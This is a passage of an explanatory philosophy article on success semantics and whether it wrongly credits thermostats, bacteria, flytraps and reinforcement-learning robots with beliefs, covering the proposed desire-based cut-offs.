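# Does success semantics credit thermostats and bacteria with beliefs? The liberality objection and the proposed cut-offs

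## What does success semantics say a belief is?

In the philosophy of mind, success semantics is a theory of what beliefs are about and what would make them true. According to the theory, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which actions based on the belief fulfil the agent's desires. Suppose a belief leads someone to walk to a shop, and the walk will get them what they want if the shop is open. On this theory, they believe that the shop is open. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and J. T. Whyte turned it into a general theory in the 1990 article *Success Semantics*.

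The "content" of a mental state is the claim about the world that it carries, and so what makes the state true or false. A thought can be about a papaya, but it is not obvious what relation between a piece of brain and a fruit could make that so. In *Success semantics*, Nanay (2012) counts the theory among the most elegant attempts to explain this relation naturalistically, which means without assuming meaning or aboutness from the start.

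Success semantics seems to imply that even thermostats and bacteria have beliefs. A thermostat has an inner state that turns on the heating, which brings the room to the set temperature if the room is too cold. Much the same description fits a bacterium swimming towards food, a plant growing towards light and a simple controller trained by reward. If a belief is only a state that steers a system to a goal when some condition holds, then all of these have beliefs. The liberality objection to a theory of belief or representation is that it attributes them to too many systems. Here, a representation is any inner state with content, and beliefs are one kind of representation. Whether the objection is fair depends a good deal on how the theory is worded, and the wording has changed since Ramsey.

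### Ramsey's chicken

Ramsey put the idea forward in "Facts and Propositions" (1927), a paper partly inspired by reading the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce. Ramsey remarks that one can say a chicken believes caterpillars of a certain sort to be poisonous and mean "merely" that it leaves them alone because of unpleasant experiences connected with them (the passage is reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, 2019). More generally, Ramsey says that "any set of actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" might count as a belief that p.

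A chicken that leaves the caterpillars alone avoids getting sick if they are poisonous, but misses a meal if they are harmless. Abstaining is useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous, so by the formula, the chicken believes that they are poisonous. The formula also allows for false beliefs, as any theory of content must. A chicken that passes over a harmless lookalike behaves the same way but gains nothing, so its belief is false.

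The formula is much less restrictive than the example. Ramsey's chicken has learned from bad meals, but the formula does not require learning, so a chick hatched with the same aversion would satisfy it equally well. It also does not require any particular sort of inner state, since Ramsey treats the mental side of the chicken's belief as part of its behaviour.

Ramsey proposed this account for simple cases of belief, and his model from the beginning was an animal. As Nanay points out, he expressly set aside beliefs that people express in words or other symbols and consciously assert. The account uses a belief's usefulness to settle what its truth condition is, but whether that condition holds depends on the world, and the account is not a theory of truth. Ramsey thought that calling a belief true adds next to nothing to stating it, and Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*,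 warn against confusing the chicken formula with the pragmatist doctrine that truth is whatever works.

### Whyte's principle and its two clauses

Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On this account, a belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is. Whyte replaces utility with the fulfilment of desire and treats the belief as a cause of action, whereas Ramsey identified it with the actions themselves.

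Since this explains truth by way of desire, one also wants to know what makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another. The natural answer mirrors the first principle. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, sets the two side by side, roughly as follows:

- Belief clause: a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind those actions.
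- Desire clause: a desire is for the outcome that actions based on it are sure to bring about when the beliefs behind those actions are true.

Suppose a woman has two inner states, B and D, whose contents are not yet settled. When she wants a cookie, B causes her to go to the cupboard. When she wants to keep the cookies from her children, B causes her to go to the cupboard and move the packet to a higher shelf. When she wants to avoid buying more than she needs, B causes her to walk past the cookies in the supermarket. These actions have little in common, but each gets her what she wants if there are cookies in the cupboard. By the belief clause, B is therefore the belief that there are cookies in the cupboard.

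The desire clause applies to D in the same way. Together with B, D makes her go to the cupboard. When she believes instead that the cookies are in the tin by the kettle, D makes her go to the tin, and when she believes there are none left in the house, it makes her go to the shop. If the beliefs are true, each of these trips ends with her eating a cookie, so D is the desire to eat one.

The belief clause can be stated more exactly using a(b, d), the action that belief b and desire d would cause together. The truth condition of b is p if, for every d with which b could combine, a(b, d) fulfils d whenever p holds. This is too loose, because any condition stronger than p also passes. If cookies in the cupboard guarantee success, so do cookies in the cupboard on a Tuesday. Ramsey's "necessary and sufficient" rules out the Tuesday condition, but the necessity requirement faces the problem that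 false beliefs sometimes lead to success. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) describes a traveller who wrongly thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, reply that truth is necessary for the success of all the actions the belief could lead to, taken together, so a single lucky success is not a counterexample.

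Few actions depend on one belief alone. The woman goes to the cupboard because she also believes that it is in the kitchen and that she is allowed to eat what is in it. Nanay and Papineau both describe the usual answer, which is to treat the belief clause as a set of simultaneous equations. B combines with some beliefs to produce one action and with different beliefs to produce another. One then looks for the truth conditions that, assigned to all her beliefs together, make every action succeed when the beliefs behind it are true.

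The two clauses still depend on each other. Papineau compares them to a single equation with two unknowns, because if one assignment of contents fits, swapping what the terms refer to in both beliefs and desires produces another that also fits. If we replace "cookies" with "cabbages" throughout, the woman believes that there are cabbages in the cupboard and wants to eat one. If there were cabbages there, reaching in would get her one, so the clauses are satisfied just as well as before. Something other than the two clauses therefore has to fix what at least some desires are for. Papineau appeals to the results that desires have the biological purpose of producing, and so to teleosemantics, the family of theories that derive content from biological function. Whyte appeals to what makes a basic desire go away while reinforcing the behaviour that led to it.

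### From a guarantee to a better chance

Suppose the cookies are where the woman thinks they are, but somebody has locked the cupboard. All the beliefs she acts on are true, yet she gets no cookie. Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that ignorance threatens success as much as error does, and Simon Blackburn repeated the point in 2005. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, so the locked door makes one of the woman's beliefs false. Nanay answers with a dilemma. If the extra belief is whatever people need in order to be moved to act, it is too weak to guarantee success, because people often try things that they think merely have a chance of working. If it is defined as the belief whose truth secures success, the guarantee holds by stipulation and the theory is empty. Nanay therefore gives up the guarantee and requires only that a state's correctness raise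 the probability that the action will succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Blackburn keeps the link with success but reverses its direction, so that truth is part of the explanation when an action succeeds other than by accident, though it does not ensure success.

Dokic and Engel think the retreat is unnecessary. They keep the full guarantee by arguing that acting successfully puts the agent in a position to know that nothing was in the way. Someone who lifts a glass could, on reflection, justifiably conclude that it was not glued to the table, and in that sense implicitly believes that it was not. González de Prado Salas has what looks like a decisive reply, which is that this argument supplies implicit beliefs only when the action succeeds. The cases that need explaining are failures, where the defender of the guarantee has to find a false belief that explains the failure.

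González de Prado Salas also sees a difficulty that remains in the weaker formulations. The list of possible obstacles is endless, and we can separate what a belief is about from the mere absence of obstacles only by comparing many different actions based on it. This is hardest for creatures with few actions to compare, such as young children and animals. Even if their states have content, the theory may not specify exactly what it is.

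The weaker wording does not exclude simple systems. It requires only that a system do better when the world is a certain way, and a bacterium can meet that standard just as the woman can. A defender of the original principle might have hoped to exclude the bacterium because it often swims the right way and finds no food, but the woman is not guaranteed her cookie either.

### Having content and having a particular content

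A theory might explain why a state has any content at all, as a belief does and a kidney stone does not, or why it has its particular content, for example why B is about cookies rather than cabbages. These are easy to confuse, but only the second explanation can take for granted that the state is a belief.

The two readings differ in logical form. On the narrow reading, the theory is a conditional: if a state is a belief, then its truth condition is the success condition of the behaviour it produces, meaning the condition under which that behaviour reaches its goal. This implies nothing about whether thermostats have beliefs, because it applies only to things already known to have them. On the wide reading, to be a belief is to have a success condition of this kind, so any system whose inner states have one has beliefs. The liberality objection has force only against the wide reading.

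Ramsey's formula invites the wide reading, though its phrase "might be called" is tentative. It starts with sets of actions and moves to beliefs without first restricting who can have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reads it this way, as sympathy for the view that a full belief that p just is a set of actions that tends to turn out well where p is true. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad 2017), a master's thesis that defends the theory, openly adopts the wide reading and attributes it to most of the theory's supporters. On this account, a state of a person is the belief that there is a desk in their room because it is disposed to combine with their desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if there were a desk there. For instance, somebody who wants exactly one desk will turn down a friend's offer of another. Shojaeenejad's stated aim is to explain what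 it is for a brain state to represent anything, in terms that do not presuppose representation. That aim supports the wide reading, although the account of the desk belief, taken alone, could be read as explaining only why the belief is about a desk and not a chair.

Papineau, by contrast, uses the belief clause to fix the contents of states that count as beliefs on other evidence. Before introducing the clause, Papineau argues separately that human beings really have an inner structure of beliefs and desires, which is one of several designs that evolution could have produced. Insects, in Papineau's description, have many hard-wired routines that serve short-term needs but can scarcely adjust them to information about their surroundings, whereas people can work out that a new confectionery shop around the corner is a way to get chocolate. Whyte's principle is worded in the same way, since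 its subject is "a belief's truth-condition", although Whyte's larger ambition of explaining content from the ground up suggests the wide reading.

Dokic and Engel's remarks support both readings. They write that the principle yields truth conditions "given an organism with beliefs and desires", which is a clear statement of the narrow reading. Yet they also describe it as first and foremost a thesis about truth aptness, meaning whether something has truth conditions at all. Perhaps they mean only that the principle concerns truth conditions and not truth. Taken literally, though, the remark raises the first question again, and with it the question of whether a thermostat has beliefs.

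Anyone who adopts the narrow reading needs a separate account of which systems have beliefs. Without one, the theory leaves unexplained much of what made belief puzzling. Papineau's contrast with insects begins such an account, but it is already a cut-off, an extra condition meant to separate believers from everything else, and it does not come from the idea of success.

### Representation without belief

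Even on the wide reading, showing that a state has content does not show that it is a belief. Nanay's revised theory, on which correctness raises the chance of success, covers only "pragmatic representations". These are the states that immediately guide an action, such as the one that sets the direction and grip of a hand reaching for an apple. They can be correct or incorrect, but Nanay denies that they are beliefs.

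The argument rests on a science museum demonstration. A visitor puts on goggles that shift everything to the left, throws a basketball at a basket and misses to the left. After several attempts the throws go in. When the goggles come off, the visitor misses again, and accuracy returns only with more practice. Nanay argues that during this last stage the visitor's beliefs stay the same while the state guiding the throw changes. A belief could not change independently of the beliefs it is supposed to rest on, so the guiding state is not a belief. The premise that all the visitor's beliefs stay the same is too strong, since somebody who keeps missing presumably comes to believe that the throws are going wide. But the argument needs only the plausible claim that beliefs about where the basket is do not change.

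If Nanay is right, the liberality objection is two objections, and one could succeed without the other. One is that success semantics credits bacteria with inner states that can be correct or incorrect. The other is that it credits them with beliefs, which is a bolder claim. Nanay holds that any animal able to flee a predator or chase prey must have pragmatic representations, including animals that may be incapable of belief, and links this point to Ramsey's chicken. Ramsey was willing to call the chicken's state a belief. On Nanay's version of the theory, a chicken that avoids the right caterpillars has shown that it represents something, but not whether it believes anything.

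## How does a thermostat, a bacterium or a plant come out as a believer?

On the wide reading of success semantics, finding out what a system believes takes four steps. We pick out an inner state that causes the system to do something, describe the behaviour, identify the goal it serves, and work out the condition under which the behaviour achieves that goal. That condition is the state's content.

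De Souza Filho (2022), in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, adds that the system must use the state as a proxy for the condition, meaning that the state guides the behaviour by standing in for something outside the system. An eagle's wing has the biological goal of soaring, but the eagle does not use the wing's state as a sign of anything, so the wing represents nothing. Very simple systems can still meet this requirement.

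### A thermostat in a cold draught

A thermostat set to 20 °C closes its switch when the sensor cools to 19.5 °C and opens it again at 20.5 °C. The inner state is the closed switch, the behaviour is running the heating, and the goal is a room at 20 °C. Running the heating achieves that goal only if the room is colder than 20 °C. The closed switch therefore has the content that the room is too cold, and if every state with a success condition is a belief, the thermostat believes that the room is too cold.

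The belief's content differs slightly from its cause. The switch closes at 19.5 °C, but heating would also bring a room at 19.8 °C closer to the target of 20 °C, so the success condition is that the room is below 20 °C. The switch stays closed until the room reaches 20.5 °C, so the thermostat has a false belief during the last half degree of every heating cycle. This odd result disappears if the goal is instead to keep the room between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C with as little switching as possible, because heating the room to the top of that range then serves the goal.

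In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), a founder of artificial intelligence research, reaches much the same conclusion by another route. He describes a thermostat that turns the heat on one degree below its setting, turns it off one degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. He ascribes three beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He matches sentences to the machine's states so that, as far as possible, the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, he prefers the match that uses the fewest beliefs. He therefore ascribes to the thermostat no beliefs about the weather, about whether the heat is on, or about its own beliefs. It also doesn't need to understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language. The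 four steps yield the belief that the room is OK only if leaving the heat as it is counts as a behaviour.

McCarthy concedes that thermostats are easy to understand without ascribing beliefs to them, and says he defends the ascription "partly as a provocation". In a draft of a later article, he compares the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would need numbers if zero and one were the only cases, but a general theory of number includes them.

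The same article, McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), contains an example of a false belief. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that a control left on a window sill in a cold draught would "think" the entire room was cold and make the bed too hot. McCarthy remarks that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. The four steps also imply that the control has a false belief, because extra heat helps the sleeper only if the room is cold, and it is not.

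Two of McCarthy's other examples show where his method and success semantics differ. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered which of the thermostats had a mistaken belief. None had, because the fault was a stuck valve. As in the locked cupboard example, the beliefs are true but the action fails. In the other example, someone has cut a thermostat's wires to the furnace. McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps with the repair. This is awkward for success semantics, because the switch no longer causes any heating and so has a success condition only if we count what it would cause in a working system.

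### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long helical filaments. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a "run". When one or more reverse, the bundle breaks up and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a new direction. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015), in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, followed 2,551 swimming cells and found that runs typically last 0.64 seconds and tumbles 0.19 seconds, and that cells turn by 57 degrees on average. In a 1972 track reproduced in *Chemotaxis 1* (Lecuit, 2021), a normal cell makes 26 runs in 29.5 seconds. A mutant that cannot navigate made only one run in its 7.2-second track.

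The cell tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so runs in a good direction last longer and the cell gradually drifts towards food without steering. To do this it has to compare concentrations over time. Berg (1988) explains that comparing the front of the cell with the back would not work, because a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so every new direction would seem favourable.

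*Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network with reduced number of components* (Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues, 2025) describes the machinery. Receptors in the cell membrane control an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. Phosphorylated CheY binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, the level of phosphorylated CheY falls, and the cell keeps running.

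A second, slower process acts as a memory. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors and another removes them, which gradually returns the receptors to a middling level of activity even if the food stays. Because the tags lag behind the current concentration, they reflect what it was a few seconds ago. In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), Segall, Block and Berg measured how far back this memory goes by giving pulses and steps of chemicals to tethered cells. They found that a cell in effect compares the past second with the three seconds before it and responds to the difference. Mutants that could neither add nor remove the tags still responded to the past second but did not make this comparison.

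The bacterium's inner state is a low level of phosphorylated CheY, its behaviour is running on without tumbling, and its goal is to reach more food. Running on serves that goal if there is more food ahead, so the state's content is that there is more food ahead. The state can be false. In a tethered cell, the level falls when an experimenter releases a chemical nearby, even though there may be nothing better ahead and the cell cannot go there anyway. A free cell that passed the richest spot half a second ago may also keep running, because conditions over the past second were still better than over the three seconds before.

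The bacterium's memory plays no part in the derivation, even though it may seem to make the bacterium a better candidate for belief than the thermostat. Kargeti and colleagues deleted the enzyme that adds the methyl groups and let the strain evolve for 30 rounds, selecting the cells that spread furthest through soft agar. The best lines recovered about half the normal spread and drifted up chemical gradients again, apparently without the usual short-term memory. If some state in these cells still prolongs runs towards food, it has the same success condition as before, and so the same content.

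### What does a magnetosome indicate?

Some aquatic bacteria contain magnetosomes, which *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* describes as membrane-covered crystals of the magnetic minerals magnetite or greigite. A chain of these crystals aligns the cell with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards to the north, so a cell that follows it north also swims down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for it. The inner state is the alignment of the chain, the behaviour is swimming in that direction, and the goal is to reach water with little oxygen. On success semantics, the alignment therefore has the content that oxygen-poor water lies in that direction.

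The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a difficulty about these bacteria in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby could lead the bacteria upwards to their death. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they have then misrepresented the world. But if their function is to indicate local magnetic north, they have worked correctly and the bacteria were unlucky. Natural selection does not seem to decide between the two functions, because the magnetosomes could indicate oxygen-poor water only by indicating magnetic north, so selection for one was also selection for the other.

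This is a case of indeterminacy of content, in which the facts about the system fit several contents and favour none of them. A second sensor would not remove the indeterminacy. If the bacteria also detected deep water by its darkness, their state might represent oxygen-poor water, or it might represent "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske himself responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing.

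Success semantics appears to do better, because it derives content from the conditions under which behaviour succeeds. Swimming towards magnetic north benefits a bacterium only if there is less oxygen there, so the success condition concerns oxygen. However, this result depends on how the goal is described. If the goal were described as following the field, the content would be magnetic north.

Dretske's example also simplifies the biology. According to *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, the field aligns the cells passively, and they navigate mainly by responding to oxygen. The field helps by confining their search to a line rather than three dimensions. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* distinguishes two kinds of cell. "Axial" cells track oxygen as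 they swim and turn back when it rises. When researchers reversed the magnetic field, these cells stayed in the same layer, so Dretske's magnet would not misdirect them. "Polar" cells swim in a fixed direction relative to the field as long as oxygen is above a threshold, so a reversed field should send them the wrong way.

In both kinds, a state that responds to oxygen is a better candidate for representation than the alignment of the chain, which is more like a rail the cell runs along. But Dretske's question applies to the oxygen-responsive state too. *A Two‐Protein Chemoreceptor Complex Regulates Oxygen Thresholds in Bacterial Magneto‐Aerotaxis* traces the retreat from oxygen in one well-studied species to a receptor that works through a small helper molecule inside the cell, so one can ask whether the receptor's state is about the oxygen in the water or the condition of that molecule.

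### A plant that counts to two

The leaf of a Venus flytrap forms a trap with two lobes, each with three or four trigger hairs. *Stretch-activated ion channels identified in the touch-sensitive structures of carnivorous Droseraceae plants* reports that bending any one hair sets off an action potential, an electrical signal like those in nerves. According to *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*, one signal has no effect, two close the trap, three start production of a hormone that prepares the plant for digestion, and more than five increase digestion.

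The two signals must come close together, within about 20 seconds according to *Abundance of Cysteine Endopeptidase Dionain in Digestive Fluid of Venus Flytrap* and within 30 according to *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm*. The latter attributes the timing to calcium, which rises briefly inside the cells after each signal. It adds that the plant does not respond to the first touch because closing on a false alarm, or on an insect that has not fully landed, would waste energy and time.

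Here the inner state is the raised calcium after the second signal, the behaviour is snapping shut, and the goal is to catch prey. Snapping shut catches prey only if an animal is in the trap, so the state's content is that an animal is there. Brushing a hair twice with a pencil therefore gives the plant a false belief, as does closing the trap with an electric current without touching a hair. Later signals have other contents. Releasing digestive enzymes benefits the plant only if the catch is worth digesting, and *Venus flytraps' metabolome analysis discloses the metabolic fate of prey animal foodstock* describes the plant as using the signals to estimate the size and nutrient content of its prey.

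Philosophers call states like these "detectors". In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defines a detector as a state that is triggered by a specific kind of stimulus, produces a specific effect and is usually innate. Animals with nervous systems have detectors too. A cricket has a nerve cell that fires when its ears pick up ultrasound, and this firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away from a hunting bat. Beliefs seem very different. Artiga points out that someone might come to believe that it rained yesterday because of puddles, the sound of rain or another person's remark, and might then take an umbrella, stay at home or draw further conclusions.

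### Hormones and saliva

Some people accept that a flytrap represents its prey. The four steps apply just as well to a hormone, though hardly anyone wants to say that a hormone represents anything. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, produces antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys hold back water. The inner state is a high level of the hormone, the behaviour is holding back water, the goal is to keep the blood's concentration steady, and the content is that the blood is too concentrated. An injection of the hormone after several glasses of water would produce a false belief.

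De Souza Filho accepts that the hormone passes the test, because the kidneys use it as a proxy for concentrated blood and their response has a success condition. Following Peter Schulte, he concludes that the test is too weak, since the hormone is clearly not a representation. It is also unclear who would have the belief. Presumably the person would not, since they may have no idea how concentrated their blood is.

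Kim Sterelny's example is saliva. Saliva starts to break down whatever is in the mouth, which is useful only if there is food there, so saliva would represent the presence of food. If someone's mouth waters at the smell of somebody else's dinner, the saliva would misrepresent food as present. This example is weaker than the hormone example because saliva itself helps break down the food, so it looks more like the behaviour than like an inner state that guides the behaviour.

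### Where do the goals come from?

Each derivation assumes a goal in its third step. De Souza Filho requires only that there be a goal and leaves open what determines it. But the source of the goal matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to explain content without assuming it.

A thermostat's goal comes from the people who design, install and set it. They want a warm room, and that want is already a mental state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of where content originally comes from would be circular if it rested on functions that derive from such mental states. A success semanticist can therefore say that the thermostat's content derives from the content of people's mental states. This makes the thermostat a less troubling example than its fame suggests. Its content is still definite, because once somebody has set the dial to 20 °C, there is a clear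 answer to whether running the heating succeeds.

The bacterium is harder to dismiss, since nobody designed it. Teleosemantics derives its goals from evolution. On the usual version, a trait's function is what earlier traits of that type did that led natural selection to favour them. Magnetosomes led some bacteria down into water where they could survive, and those bacteria left more descendants, so magnetosomes have the function of leading bacteria to such water. A trait can have a function in this sense without anyone intending it, and it keeps that function even when it fails to perform it, which makes room for false representations.

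De Souza Filho gives two conditions for representation on the teleosemantic view. The behaviour that a state triggers must have a biological function, and the system must use the state as a proxy for something outside itself. His example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims away from light. It meets both conditions, because selection favoured the avoidance and the cell's direction depends on where the light is. Papineau uses biological purposes to settle what human desires are for, and paramecia have such purposes too, whether or not they desire anything.

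### How the goal changes the content

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. Its visual state might be about flies, about small dark moving things or about food. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, argues that it is about food, because striking helped ancestral frogs only when it brought them food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an infected fly would not have helped the frog either, nor would a healthy one caught with a crow nearby, so by the same reasoning the content may have to be "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could not have the function of producing states that match such a complicated condition, because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information.

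Paul Pietroski's objection, which the same entry describes, uses an invented species called the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they like being in it. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. If the goal of climbing is to see something red, the state is about red. If the goal is whatever selection favoured, the state is about the absence of predators, even though no kimu may ever have noticed a predator. Pietroski finds the second answer absurd.

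The simple systems face the same choice:

| Inner state | Goal | Resulting content |
|---|---|---|
| Closed switch in a thermostat | A room at 20 °C | The room is below 20 °C |
| Closed switch in a thermostat | A sensor at 20 °C | The air at the sensor is below 20 °C |
| Low phosphorylated CheY in *E. coli* | More food | There is more food ahead |
| Low phosphorylated CheY in *E. coli* | More molecules on the receptors | There are more such molecules ahead |
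| Aligned magnetosomes | Oxygen-poor water | Oxygen-poor water lies this way |
| Aligned magnetosomes | Following the magnetic field | Magnetic north lies this way |
| Calcium after two signals in a flytrap | Catching prey | There is an animal in the trap |
| Calcium after two signals in a flytrap | Closing on anything that moves | Something is moving in the trap |

The choice also determines what counts as a mistake. In the cold draught, the blanket control is mistaken if its belief is about the room, but not if it is about the air around its sensor.

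Teleosemantics rules out some of these goals, since closing on a pencil never helped a flytrap, but it leaves others open. Artiga notes that the cricket's nerve cell might represent a bat, a predator or a deadly flying mammal, and argues that which one it is doesn't affect whether the cell represents anything at all. That seems right, but the choice matters more if the state is supposed to be a belief. Unlike the woman with the cookies, a cricket that only steers away gives us no range of actions to compare, which is the most extreme form of González de Prado Salas's difficulty.

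### The objection as an argument

With these cases in hand, the liberality objection can take the following form:

1. A state is a belief that p if it causes behaviour that fulfils the system's desires when p holds. (This is success semantics on the wide reading, somewhat simplified.)
2. For the purposes of premise 1, a system has a desire if its behaviour has a goal, whether from design or from natural selection.
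3. Thermostats, bacteria and flytraps have inner states that cause behaviour, and the behaviour reaches its goal when a certain condition holds.
4. Therefore, thermostats, bacteria and flytraps have beliefs.
5. But they do not have beliefs.
6. Therefore, success semantics on the wide reading is false, if premise 2 is granted.

Most of the published objections make a parallel argument about representation, with "represents" in place of "believes", and most target teleosemantics. De Souza Filho traces the complaint to Jerry Fodor, who denied in 1986 that paramecia represent light, and to Sterelny's discussion of saliva in 1995. Tyler Burge pressed it in 2010 with the examples of amoebas, flatworms and magnetic bacteria, and objected that talk of representation adds nothing to the explanation of what they do. Michael Rescorla and Schulte later used magnetic bacteria too. Artiga reports wide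 agreement that naturalistic theories imply that many detectors are representations. He accepts this result, but most philosophers count it against the theories, and either reject them or add a condition to block it.

Premise 5 is much easier to defend when the argument is about belief than when it is about representation. It is very odd to say that a flytrap believes there is a fly in it, but much less odd to say that its calcium level represents a fly.

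The biology makes premise 3 hard to deny, and anyone who prefers the narrow reading rejects premise 1. The remaining premise, premise 2, refers to a goal where Ramsey's successors refer to a desire, and none of the four steps shows that a bacterium has a desire.

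## Do the theory's own demands about desire keep such systems out?

A defender of success semantics can reply that the liberality objection works against Ramsey's sentence but not against the developed theory. Ramsey wrote about useful actions, and swimming towards food is useful to a bacterium whether or not it wants anything. Whyte wrote about actions that fulfil a desire, and by his principle a state has a truth condition only if it combines with desires to cause actions. On this principle, a system without desires has no beliefs, however reliably its states steer it to a goal.

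The principle also covers "any desire" the belief might combine with. The woman's belief about the cookies serves several of her desires, but a thermostat seems to have only one fixed goal and no inner state that amounts to wanting it.

The word "any" does not exclude a system whose state can combine with only one desire. Whatever guarantees the fulfilment of that desire guarantees it for every desire the state can combine with, so the system meets the requirement. The only drawback is that the state's content is less definite, because there are fewer actions to compare.

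Besides, most thermostats have a dial. In many older models, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and the dial sets how far it must bend to turn on the heating. Suppose we treat the strip's shape as a belief and the dial's position as a desire. When the strip has the shape it takes at 18 °C, the heating comes on at every setting above 18 °C and stays off at every setting below. All of these responses are right only if the room is at 18 °C, so by Whyte's principle the strip's shape means that the room is at 18 °C. This content is more precise than the "too cold" of a thermostat with a fixed setting.

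The thermostat also meets the desire clause, since setting the dial to 20 °C leads to a room at 20 °C if the strip registers the temperature correctly. Many philosophers define desire in much this way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Even Schroeder, who opposes this sort of view, calls it the "standard theory" of desire. A defender who wants to exclude the thermostat needs a stricter account of desire.

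### Desires that go away

Whyte needed a separate account of what desires are for, because the belief and desire clauses cannot settle this by themselves. His 1991 article "The Normal Rewards of Success" starts from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. That idea is too simple. As Chandler (2006) notes in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition.

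Whyte's solution is to add reinforcement. Sour milk may remove someone's appetite, but it won't encourage them to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. In Chandler's reconstruction, a desire D is for an outcome G under two conditions:

- D causes some action, the action brings about G, and G makes D go away.
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause the same action in future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and eats some. Their desire is for chocolate because eating it makes the desire go away and makes them more likely to go to the fridge the next time the desire comes back.

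Whyte calls desires of this kind "basic" and does not claim that all desires are basic. Someone who wants to be cremated, for example, cannot learn from getting what they wanted, because they will be dead. The theory therefore assigns content in three steps. Reinforcement determines what the basic desires are for, those desires determine the truth conditions of beliefs through the belief clause, and those beliefs determine what the remaining desires are for through the desire clause.

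Shojaeenejad stresses that the outcome only has to be one that would reinforce the behaviour, whether or not it ever does, so a creature that came into existence a moment ago could already have basic desires. Dretske, by contrast, ties content to what an animal has actually learned.

### What does reinforcement exclude?

This account excludes the thermostat. A warm room opens the switch, so one could say that a state has gone away, but this does not make the thermostat more likely to run the heating next time. The dial setting does not meet even the first condition, because it stays at 20 °C when the room reaches that temperature.

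*E. coli* is a less clear case. A run lasts longer when it takes the cell towards food, which looks a little like reinforcement. But Whyte requires a lasting change that makes the same action more likely the next time the desire is present. The cell's memory covers about four seconds, and after a tumble the cell sets off in a new direction, no more likely to repeat the one that worked. Food also doesn't end the state in the right way, since the receptors return to their middling level of activity whether or not the cell has had enough. Natural selection has made successful ways of swimming more common, but by changing which cells exist rather than what one cell tends to do. On a strict reading, the bacterium has no basic desires and so no beliefs.

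Learning machines are much harder to exclude. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, so that actions followed by reward become more likely. This meets Whyte's second condition almost by definition. A simple controller may still fail the first, because the reward can be just a number that the training program supplies, and there can be no inner state that drives the behaviour and then goes away.

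It is easy to add one. Suppose a small robot sets a marker in its memory when its battery runs low, and drives around while the marker is there. Reaching the charging dock removes the marker, and the learning rule makes the robot more likely to repeat the moves that got it there. On Whyte's account, the robot has a basic desire to reach the dock. If another inner state combines with the marker to make the robot turn left, and turning left gets it to the dock when the dock is on the left, the robot also believes that the dock is on the left. Few people who object to crediting thermostats with beliefs would accept this result.

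Engineers often stop a policy from changing once training is over. The robot then drives to the dock just as it did before, but arriving there no longer makes any behaviour more likely, so on this theory it has lost its desire and its beliefs. That seems wrong, since a person who could no longer learn from rewards after an injury could presumably still want lunch. A defender might say that arriving would reinforce the behaviour if somebody switched the learning back on, but the same kind of claim is true of a thermostat, which would learn if somebody fitted it with the right chip.

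### Imitation cherries

Whyte saw that the two conditions do not always pick out what someone wants. Suppose a woman wants real cherries but cannot tell them from good imitations. Eating imitations removes her desire and makes her more likely to buy from the same shop, even though she did not get what she wanted. If instead someone forces real cherries down her throat, she gets what she wanted, but no action of hers led to this, so there is nothing to reinforce.

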